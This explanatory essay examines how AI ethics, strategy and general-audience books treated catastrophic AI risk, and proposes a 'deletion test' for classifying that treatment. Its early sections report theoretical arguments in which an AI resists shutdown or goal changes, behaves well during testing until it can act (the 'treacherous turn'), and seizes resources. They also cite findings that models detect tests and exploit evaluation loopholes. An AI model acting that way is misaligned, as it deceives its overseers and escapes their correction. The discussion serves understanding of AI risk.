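# How AI Ethics and Business Books Presented Catastrophic AI Risk to Executives, 2015 to 2025

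## The original arguments about catastrophic AI risk and the books written for executives

Between 2015 and 2025, publishers released dozens of books explaining artificial intelligence (AI) to managers, company directors and professionals. Most of these books teach readers how to make money with the technology, or how to keep it from getting their company into trouble. In the same years, a small group of philosophers and computer scientists argued that AI might do harm on a far larger scale, and by 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had endorsed that warning. Its coverage in books available to business readers ranged from a book-length argument to a passing mention of killer robots. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often these themes appear in business books, so any judgement about the genre rests on close reading of particular titles.

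A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, including human extinction and lesser disasters. An existential risk is a narrower kind, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Much of the early literature on AI concerned existential risk, and its best-known text is *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom complained that the founders of AI research had expected machines to match people but had hardly considered what would happen if machines went on to surpass them. In a later interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said that two of his aims were to draw attention to the risk that would come with success in AI research and to break the problem into pieces that academics could work on. He was not writing for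 executives, although some famous ones read his work.

### Bostrom's argument in four premises

Bostrom did not set his argument out formally. Others have tried to, among them the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) and Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*. Their reconstructions differ in detail, but together they yield four premises and a conclusion:

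1. Machines may come to exceed human ability in nearly every cognitive field, and the first to do so may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals. A very capable machine could have almost any final goal, including one that leaves no room for human welfare.
3. Most goals reward gaining power. Whatever the machine is ultimately for, resources and freedom from interference will help it.
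4. Control may have to work the first time, because a machine with hostile goals would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

*Conclusion:* building such a machine before anyone knows how to control it could bring about human extinction or something comparably bad.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive field. Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow soon after AGI, based on an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

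Bostrom gave the idea a simple form, which the policy researcher Miles Brundage summarised in a review of the book. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explained, the growth of intelligence depends on the effort that goes into improving a system and on how hard the system is to improve:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

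A system's rate of improvement equals optimisation power, the effort put into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Past a crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so the effort rises with the system's ability. If effort is proportional to ability and difficulty stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in proportion to ability, ability grows at a constant rate.

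The argument therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, as early readers pointed out. The economist Robin Hanson saw intelligence as many separate skills, with no single improvement that would raise them all, and doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, suspected that rising complexity might stall AI research, though eight years later he signed a public warning about extinction. These objections weaken the second half of the premise more than the first. Machines could still overtake people, but if they did so slowly, with many systems at a similar level, no single system would necessarily gain a decisive advantage, and people would have more time to correct mistakes.

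**Goals and intelligence.** The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, because Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. One such agent is an excellent planner whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another, which became far more famous, has the final goal of making paperclips.

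People often object that a truly intelligent being would see that such a life is pointless, or would work out that killing is wrong. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if moral facts exist, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp those facts or act on them. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives a similar answer to two critics who thought that a clever enough paperclip-maker would recognise its error. He accuses them of confusing facts with values.

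The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence could have goals that are bad for us. Concluding that it probably will requires further claims. Häggström supplies two: only a tiny share of possible value systems put human welfare first, and a small mistake in copying human values might be enough for disaster. This step is easy to lose in retelling. A 2024 Quillette retrospective on Bostrom's book glossed "orthogonal to" as "at variance with" human goals, which turns a claim of independence into a claim of conflict.

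Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The sand-counter, for example, cannot count once someone has switched it off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to stay on even though it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, since a later version with a different goal would stop counting. More computing power and raw material would let it count faster. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that human bodies contain usable matter and that human life depends on many more resources nearby. A machine that took those resources could therefore kill everyone without malice.

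Bostrom acknowledged that an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or because it has a goal about what sort of agent to be. He also disliked the word "drives", which the researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for the same tendencies in 2008. He observed that filing a tax return helps people reach most of their other goals, but nobody feels a drive to do it.

An off switch is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to specify. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score. If shutdown scores too low, the machine will resist it. If shutdown scores too high, the machine gains by provoking its overseers into pressing the button. If the designers balance the scores so that the machine is indifferent, it has an incentive to take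 large risks and force a shutdown whenever they fail to pay off. Burden also notes that this reasoning assumes an advanced AI will maximise a score consistently, which people don't do even though they are intelligent. Whether a superintelligence would is an open question, and a reader who doubts it has a fair reason to doubt how far instrumental convergence applies.

**Control on the first attempt.** The control problem is how to keep a system under its makers' control when it is more capable than they are. Bostrom considered two kinds of solution, which the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets side by side. Makers can limit what the system is able to do, for instance by confining it, or they can shape its goals. He thought confinement was unreliable because such a system might find ways to act on the world that its makers had missed, so he put most of his hope in shaping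 its goals. Alignment, the usual name for that work, means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

Bostrom argued that testing an AI system first would not reliably show whether it was safe, because of what he called the "treacherous turn". An unfriendly system has the same reason to behave well during testing as a friendly one, since both need to pass the test to get out of the laboratory. It would show that it was unfriendly only when opposition no longer mattered. This is why Bostrom emphasised starting conditions. When the book came out, the Oxford Martin School (2014) followed him in presenting the chance to make the first move as humanity's one advantage.

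Philosophical Disquisitions identified a problem with this reply. If a dangerous system behaves exactly like a safe one, no amount of good behaviour can show which it is, and a treacherous machine might already exist. That is a real weakness in an argument that is supposed to respond to evidence. But some evidence has since appeared. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This does not establish that any model is behaving well only until it can act dangerously, but it does make passing a safety test weaker evidence of safety than an executive would probably assume.

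The original arguments differ in the strength of their conclusions. Vold and Harris conclude that someone could build an AI that threatens humanity's existence. Bostrom went considerably further in his central chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", where he took seriously the prospect that doom is the default. Neither claim depends on when such an AI is built. Brundage saw newspaper writers miss this in 2014 and 2015. They tried to debunk the worry by listing what current AI could not do, although Bostrom had allowed that superintelligence might be decades away and had argued that making it safe would also take a long time.

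### Catastrophe through misuse and conflict

A machine that escapes control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Vold and Harris use a borrowed classification that divides the risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks. In an accident, the system behaves in ways nobody intended, and Bostrom's scenario is the extreme case. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Structural risks come from how AI changes its surroundings, as when rival states race to arm themselves with it and each becomes more willing to take risks.

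AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being superintelligent. A terrorist group with a pathogen could cause one with the help of a model that did just what the group asked. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They report that criminals and groups with links to states have used AI in real cyberattacks. They also describe a slower failure, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control, even though no AI system acts against them.

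Nuclear war illustrates why the distinction between catastrophic and existential risk matters. A nuclear exchange started by faulty or hasty military AI would be a catastrophe, but experts think it unlikely that it would kill everyone directly. If extinction followed, it would more probably result from ruined land and scarce food. Vold and Harris judge that AI in general is more likely to threaten extinction indirectly, in ways like these, than directly.

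In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why experts disagree, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argued that public debate gets the emphasis wrong. He located the basic danger in the power that superintelligence would confer and in the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Many people, he observed, find a rogue machine implausible and then mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. Anyone who writes for managers can make the same mistake, because dismissing a robot uprising does not address engineered pandemics or military accidents.

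### How AI ethics and AI safety grew apart

Readers outside the field tend to assume that "AI ethics" includes AI safety. Häggström quotes Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing researcher who joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 to work on safety, admitting that only months before, he had thought the two were more or less the same thing. In the same quote, Aaronson jokes that the two communities despise each other.

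AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist who founded an institute on the subject in 2000. Later researchers turned their worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward or how to supervise work too complex for a person to check. The field drew some of its money and people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to treat existential risk as a priority.

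AI ethics drew on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Its researchers examined systems already in use: software that scores defendants or job applicants, face recognition that works badly on some faces, data that companies collect without asking. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to an unjust society whose habits the system has learned and spread. Reference works from the ethics side reflect this focus on present systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* puts superintelligence last among its ten main themes, after privacy, bias, employment and others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* assigns the singularity, a related idea of runaway technological change, to the period from the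 2100s onward.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They gathered papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped the co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so the connection depends on a few people. These figures need some care because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary, and the same method classed 51% of those repeat authors as mixed. Many researchers evidently use terms from both fields. The separation is still real, and it held up when they compared the network with randomised versions.

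The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is largely about attention. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, finds that demands for the other camp to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. Some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harm that is happening now. The ethics tradition was in any case more convenient for people advising companies, because it dealt with products that companies were already buying and with victims who could sue.

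### Three kinds of book

The books that executives read about AI fall roughly into three kinds. One is the *AI ethics guide*, which tells organisations how to build, buy or govern AI responsibly. Consultants and corporate specialists write most of these guides. Examples include *Ethical Machines* (2022) by Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who runs an ethics consultancy; *Trustworthy AI* (2022) by Beena Ammanath, who led an AI institute at the consulting firm Deloitte; and *Responsible AI* (2024) by the ethics consultant Olivia Gambelin. Such authors want to give companies procedures they can adopt, such as who should review a new system, what to ask a supplier and when to stop a project. They also sell this advice for a living, and a book helps them find clients. Catastrophic risk doesn't obviously fit either purpose, because no single client can do much about it.

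A *strategy book* is a management book about gaining an advantage from AI, with ethics as a secondary concern. Business school professors are prominent among the writers. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), which treats AI as a fall in the price of prediction and works out how a firm should respond. Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School wrote *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020). Consultants also write strategy books. Paul Daugherty and James Wilson of Accenture published *Human + Machine* in 2018. Strategy writers have to persuade managers to act, usually within a few budget years, and the argument of *Superintelligence* doesn't help an insurer decide whether to automate its claims department.

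The third kind is broad books by technology leaders and journalists, written for the general public and read by executives who want to know where the industry is going. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018) about the rivalry between China and the United States. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. Founders and investors know the laboratories from the inside, but their companies and reputations depend on how the public sees AI. Journalists have less at stake and rely more on what insiders will tell them. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), about the contest between OpenAI and DeepMind, won the *Financial Times* award for business book of the year, which is some evidence that people in business consider such books relevant to them.

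The categories overlap. *Co-Intelligence* (2024), by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, gives practical advice on working with chatbots, like a strategy book, but it sold to teachers and students as well as managers. The division is still useful because it reflects what each author is trying to do for the reader, and writers teaching a procedure have less room for an unsolved problem than writers describing an era.

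### From the first warnings to the books of 2024 and 2025

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a surprise bestseller. That August, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long profile of Bostrom, quotes the line. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could mean the end of humanity. Early in 2015 Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, speaking in China, asked of those who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Business readers therefore first met the argument as the opinion of famous businessmen and a famous physicist, and many AI researchers told them to ignore it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle,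 spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

The arguments had a few early effects inside the industry. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* reports that Google created a board to review the safety and ethics of its technology when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk gave $10 million for safety research, according to Brundage. For the next several years, however, AI in most companies meant software that sorted, scored and forecast, and the best-known strategy books date from this period.

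OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and managers who had never read a book on AI could now try it themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Musk, but few people from the leading laboratories did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a 22-word statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", and listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed, this time including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within weeks surveyors were asking chief executives in other industries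 about the risk.

The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, explained that they wanted signatures from people who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies. They got those signatures, but had to leave out the argument for the risk. A business author could now cite the heads of the three best-known laboratories on the risk of extinction without discussing orthogonality, instrumental convergence or anything else in Bostrom's reasoning, and a sceptical author could dismiss the statement just as quickly.

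Bostrom's institute in Oxford closed in April 2024 (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). By then publishers were hurrying to meet the demand that ChatGPT had created. *Co-Intelligence* appeared that spring, followed in the autumn by *Supremacy*, *Nexus* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and *Genesis* by Henry Kissinger and the former technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made the optimists' case with Greg Beato in *Superagency* in January 2025, and the journalist Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, in May. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares brought the control problem back to general bookshops with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

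## How to tell whether a book treats a risk as core, speculative or decorative

For a manager comparing these books, checking whether a risk changes what the author recommends is more useful than counting mentions of it. Counting works badly because one author can joke about killer robots in every chapter, while another bases a whole programme on a single chapter about losing control of AI.

A risk is *core* to a book if it shapes the advice. It is *speculative* if the author discusses it as an uncertain prospect but would give the same advice without it. It is *decorative* if the author mentions it only to catch the reader's attention or set a mood. If the author never mentions the risk, none of the three labels applies. These categories don't come from a published scheme, and nobody has measured how often two readers applying them would agree, so the rules need to be fairly explicit.

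### The deletion test

The main test is to imagine the book without its passages on catastrophic risk and see whether the advice changes. It has four steps:

1. Mark every passage about catastrophic risk, whatever words the author uses for it.
2. List the main recommendations, meaning those to which the author gives a chapter or a place in the closing summary. Recommendations to governments and AI laboratories count too.
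3. Delete the marked passages. If a main recommendation disappears or loses its reason, the risk is core.
4. If every main recommendation survives, reread the deleted passages. If they give reasons for taking the risk seriously or for dismissing it, the risk is speculative. If they give none, it is decorative.

The second step covers only a book's main recommendations. Otherwise, a book about pricing would be classified as treating the risk as core because of one sentence in its epilogue calling for a treaty on superintelligence.

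The third step is harder to apply because good advice often has several reasons behind it. Suppose an author urges companies to test AI models before release, both because a model might help someone build a weapon and because it might reject qualified job applicants. Without the weapon risk, the advice to test still stands, but the tests it calls for may change. If the author describes separate tests for dangerous abilities, the risk is core, because those tests would no longer be needed without it. The risk is not core if the author recommends one general round of testing that the harm to job applicants would justify on its own.

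Four signs help when a full reading isn't practical: how many chapters deal with the risk, where they come, which sources the author cites, and whether any recommended action addresses the risk. The last is the best guide because it is close to the test itself. The others can mislead. A citation of Bostrom shows only that the author had heard of him, and a final chapter on the risk may be either the conclusion of the book's argument or a place for material that didn't fit elsewhere.

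### How the test relates to framing

Communication researchers ask a similar question when they study framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting certain parts of a situation and presenting them in a text so that the audience is more likely to notice, understand and remember them. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American news during the cold war presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

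Bostrom's argument performs all four of Entman's functions. The problem is a machine that nobody can control, and the cause is a goal that leaves no room for people. The judgement is that building such a machine before solving the control problem would be reckless, and the remedy is to solve that problem first. A decorative mention rarely goes beyond the problem. A speculative discussion may also cover the cause and the judgement, but only a core treatment has to include a remedy. This test is stricter than Entman's, which allowed a frame to lack some of the four functions, but it suits management books because people buy them for the remedies.

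Entman also objected that coders often add up the positive and negative statements in a text as if all of them carried equal weight with the audience. Position, repetition and links to familiar cultural symbols make a statement more salient. Even a single mention in an obscure place can stand out if it fits what the reader already believes. A decorative reference to *The Terminator* may therefore be what a reader remembers best about AI risk, although it has no effect on the book's advice.

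A book's omissions also matter. Entman observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later, and hardly treated negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. An executive who reads detailed procedures for bias and privacy could similarly assume that those two problems are most of what can go wrong with AI.

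The wording of a choice can also change people's decisions when the facts stay the same. In an experiment that Entman recounts, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, compared with 22% when they described it as letting 400 die. Still, Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. The deletion test has the same limit. It classifies what authors wrote, but finding out whether executives took any notice requires other evidence.

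### Three tables of contents

Blackman's *Ethical Machines* (2022) is the easiest of the three to place. It has a chapter on how to think about ethics, then one each on bias, explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its output) and privacy. The remaining chapters advise companies on how to write an ethics statement that has some effect, what executives should conclude and what developers should know. The publisher's description calls bias, explainability and privacy the "big three" ethical risks and presents AI ethics as a problem of risk management. Catastrophe is not core to the book, because no heading concerns it and a reader could delete any remark about superintelligence without affecting the programme. The contents page isn't detailed enough to show whether Blackman discusses catastrophe briefly, mentions it in passing or leaves it out. It also doesn't list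 every risk Blackman recognises, since the IET's book interview, *How AI can be a force for not bad*, covers the same three risks and includes the remark that there are plenty more.

*Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) starts with a child doing homework who asks Amazon's Alexa for the capital of Delaware. The first four parts of the book cover prediction, decision-making, tools and strategy, and the fifth, on society, includes chapter 19, "Beyond Business". That chapter opens by noting that much popular discussion of AI concerns society rather than business, and it quotes Elon Musk's prediction that people won't react until they see robots killing people in the street. The chapter's title and position suggest that a manager can treat AI's effects on society as a separate subject.

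Anton Zitz (2020), a reader of *Prediction Machines*, unintentionally ran something close to the deletion test. He published notes on every part of the book and never mentioned superintelligence. Under "Society" he recorded points about income, market concentration and privacy. His notes still include the book's full method for adopting AI: break the company's work into tasks, estimate the return on building or buying AI for each one, rank them, and start at the top. These are one reader's notes, and he may have skipped whatever didn't interest him, but they show that a reader can take away the book's advice without its discussion of catastrophic risk.

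*Prediction Machines* treats the risk as speculative rather than decorative, though only narrowly, because it responds to Bostrom. In a review, the blogger Bayesian Investor (2019) thought the book dismissed *Superintelligence* without quite understanding its claims, but even a poor rebuttal gives the reader reasons. The citations alone would suggest a book more concerned with the risk. The chapter 2 endnotes begin with a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough.

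The third book is the hardest to place from its table of contents. *Taming the Machine* (2024), by the AI ethicist Nell Watson, has 27 chapters between its introduction and postscript. Chapters 6 to 12 cover governance, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy, fairness and security, as an ordinary AI ethics guide might. Chapter 20 is called "Value Alignment" and chapter 26 "AGI Futures". These two chapters are a small share of the book, but the separate chapter on alignment deserves extra weight because it covers a proposed remedy and comes six chapters before the one on distant prospects.

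That supports a provisional verdict of core, but the verdict depends on how much advice Watson gives. Readers have disagreed about this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, praised the book as a clear and "actionable" guide. Simon Cocking, who reviewed it for Irish Tech News, found it strong on description but came away without clear lessons on how to use AI ethically. If his criticism also applies to the alignment chapter, deleting that chapter would remove much explanation but very little advice, and the verdict would drop to speculative.

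| Book | What its contents show | Verdict from the contents and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethical Machines* | Bias, explainability, privacy, then company procedures | Not core |
| *Prediction Machines* | Society in the last of five parts | Speculative |
| *Taming the Machine* | Separate chapters on value alignment and AGI | Core, provisionally |

### Hard cases

A book uses the risk decoratively if it opens with *The Terminator*, assures readers without giving a reason that the real issue is data quality, and never returns to the subject. A longer opening can be different. In the contents list that Penguin Random House (2020) published for *AI Ethics*, a short introduction by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, "Superintelligence, Monsters, and the AI Apocalypse" is the second chapter, before those on data, privacy, responsibility and bias. It runs to 20 pages, far more than an author needs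 to set a mood. If Coeckelbergh uses those pages to examine the argument for the risk, the book treats it as speculative, even if the later chapters would read the same without them.

When a book calls AI an "existential" threat to a firm, it may mean only that a retailer could go out of business after losing its customers to a rival with better software. Such a passage doesn't count as a mention of catastrophic risk, however alarming it sounds, because nobody outside the company faces catastrophe. The publisher's description of *Ethical Machines* uses the word in another sense, promising that Blackman won't stop to ponder "deep and existential questions". A computer search for "existential" would pick up both uses. "Alignment" also has to be read in context. Ammanath's *Trustworthy AI* (2022) has a section called "Aligning Human Values and AI Objectives" within a chapter on safety, and that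 heading could introduce either a discussion of the control problem or advice on making a product behave as its buyers expect.

A book can explain the risk fairly and still recommend nothing. Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the professions, comes close to this in *How to Think About AI* (2025). According to The Spectator's review, he calls it "disingenuous or plain daft" to dismiss talk of existential risk, but gives no concrete answers to the problems he raises. His main message is that governments, institutions and businesses must be vigilant. This advice would lose much of its urgency without the passages on superintelligent machines, but nobody could check whether a company had followed it. A recommendation should count only if it names something that a person or institution could do or refuse to do. By that rule, Susskind's book treats the risk as speculative.

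A book can treat a risk as speculative even when its author takes the danger seriously, because the label describes the risk's role in the book, not how likely the author thinks it is. An author could expect human extinction within twenty years and still fill a book with advice on choosing software suppliers.

### The selection of books and its limits

The following sections compare well-known AI ethics guides, strategy books and broader works by technology leaders and journalists. Because the books were chosen for their prominence and not at random, they favour large publishers and authors who were already famous, and they leave out most of the guides that small consultancies publish for their own clients. A percentage of business books that treat catastrophe as core would be meaningless, because nobody has a complete list of business books. Most of the selected books are in English, and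 managers who read in Chinese, German or Japanese may have met quite different arguments.

A contents page is good evidence of what an author or publisher wanted to make prominent, but poor evidence of what the chapters say. A book can discuss a risk that its contents page doesn't mention. None of the five part titles in *Prediction Machines* mentions superintelligence, but the book discusses Bostrom. A cautious chapter can also have a dramatic title.

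The three labels will also oversimplify some books. *Framing Public Life*, a later work on framing research, warns that reducing an issue to a simple theme is not straightforward. When a book falls between two categories, the reason is usually more informative than the label.

### What studies of other texts found

Researchers have studied how newspapers and social media discuss AI on a much larger scale than anyone has attempted for business books. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most relevant figures. It covers 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and classify the harms in each article, which could fall into several categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 50.6% covered societal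 risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24% covered existential risks. Those existential-risk articles, about 1,180 in total, made up fewer than 3% of all the articles collected.

The 7.24% figure is approximate and covers a fairly narrow subject. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,060 statements, but GPT-4o matched them much less well. It scored 0.60 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers kept only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the relevant statements. Their existential category covers human extinction, loss of control and misaligned AI. They put help with building chemical or biological weapons under content safety, along with sexual images and toxic speech, so the figure leaves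 out some of the reporting on catastrophic misuse.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries, using the same news database and months but different categories. In the United States, 20.0% of articles reporting harms covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations", compared with 37.3% for socioeconomic and environmental risks. Within the safety category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about weak guardrails and chatbots that lack a moral compass, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind. A count that combines the two is a poor measure of how often readers met the argument for catastrophe, and counting mentions in books has the same problem.

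Neither sample is a good guide to what executives read. The researchers could not collect most of the articles they identified, largely because of missing pages, paywalls and sign-up walls, and many business papers have paywalls. Allaham and colleagues also cite a 2020 Dutch study in which business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones. If that holds elsewhere, the business press may have given catastrophe even less space than these figures indicate.

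In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles, including some from *The Wall Street Journal*, and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, using software that groups words with related meanings into topics. They also carried out 57 interviews with people working in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three broad debates: how developers create AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and how people ought to use it. The third includes whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, which is a disagreement about remedies. The interviews show people using these ideas to make sense of their own work, which a study of books alone cannot do.

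Anthis and colleagues also describe earlier research. Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with growing hope for its uses in fields such as healthcare. Gilardi and colleagues proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that AI development should go faster.

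The philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out to reconstruct and assess three common objections from non-academic debate, without attributing the full reasoning to any particular person. This is a sensible way to test whether an objection is sound, but a comparison of books has to be stricter about who wrote what, because its purpose is to show which version of an argument a given reader would have met.

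*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* started from an existing classification of AI risks, drawn from eight government policies and 16 company policies around the world. The classification had no category for existential risk at any level, so the researchers had to add one to describe what newspapers were printing.

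## Ethical risk defined as risk to the company

Most AI ethics guides center on ethical risk, the chance that a company's AI wrongs people, such as patients or job applicants, and so brings the company legal, financial or reputational damage. A harm that doesn't damage the company falls outside this definition. As a result, the guides tend to leave out catastrophe before their authors have taken any view on superintelligence.

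### Why Blackman speaks of risk

Blackman distinguishes "AI for good" from "AI for not bad". In *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, a Pondering AI podcast interview about *Ethical Machines*, he compares good to a positive number and bad to a negative one, with zero in between. He argues that a company's first duty is to stay out of the negative numbers by not harming its employees, customers, clients or brand. He worries that companies that set out to do good will treat AI ethics as part of corporate social responsibility, far from the people who build and monitor products.

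By then he had spent about five years urging people to say "AI ethical risk", mainly because managers already know how to deal with risk. Large companies have risk officers and standard risk categories, while the word "ethics" makes many executives think of do-gooders.

In *Giving AI a moral compass*, an interview published by the software company SAP, Blackman calls the ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal risks of AI "bottom-line concerns". His example is Optum, a health services company that regulators investigated in 2019 over an AI that allegedly advised doctors and nurses to pay more attention to white patients than to sicker Black ones. The case fits both parts of the definition, because patients stood to lose care and the company faced an investigation. Blackman adds that unethical use of AI never harms just one person. He means that one system affects many people at once,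 though this is still much smaller than harm to a whole society.

Blackman recognizes that unethical conduct doesn't always put a company at risk. He says a recommendation engine that spreads disinformation about election results may be perfectly legal and still be unethical. Some companies can also withstand the damage. On the podcast People Managing People in 2026, he conceded that no argument from self-interest would persuade Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook survived the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited its users' data, and Blackman thinks it could pay a $100 million fine out of the "couch cushions". This concession matters even more for catastrophe than for bias, because the most advanced models are very expensive to train, and the companies that can afford to train them have the least to fear from a fine.

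### Three risks and a programme to manage them

Blackman thought companies were reacting to ethical problems one at a time, such as bias and then a model nobody could explain. He wrote *Ethical Machines* to give them a complete foundation. The book starts with philosophical questions, which according to a review from CEME, the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, include what a good life is, whether people have equal moral worth and whether lying is ever permissible. Blackman then takes up bias, explainability and privacy in turn.

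Bias can be hard to remove. In an example Blackman gave SAP, the law forbids a bank to consider race, ethnicity or gender when deciding who gets a mortgage. But if the bank's model approves too few applicants from some group, the bank may have to consider those categories to correct it. The bank risks an investigation either way, though for different reasons. Explainability is also difficult, and even a system's own developers may struggle with it. With all three risks, identifiable people can complain about an identifiable system, which a manager can then inspect.

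The programme begins with an ethics statement. Blackman thinks most are useless because they are too general for anyone to disagree with. Even the Ku Klux Klan, he says, would sign a statement in favour of fairness. He therefore ties each value to guardrails, which are things the company will always or never do. A company that values privacy might promise never to sell customer data to a third party, and it would then need a way to check that it keeps the promise. Five values with five guardrails each would produce 25 specific commitments.

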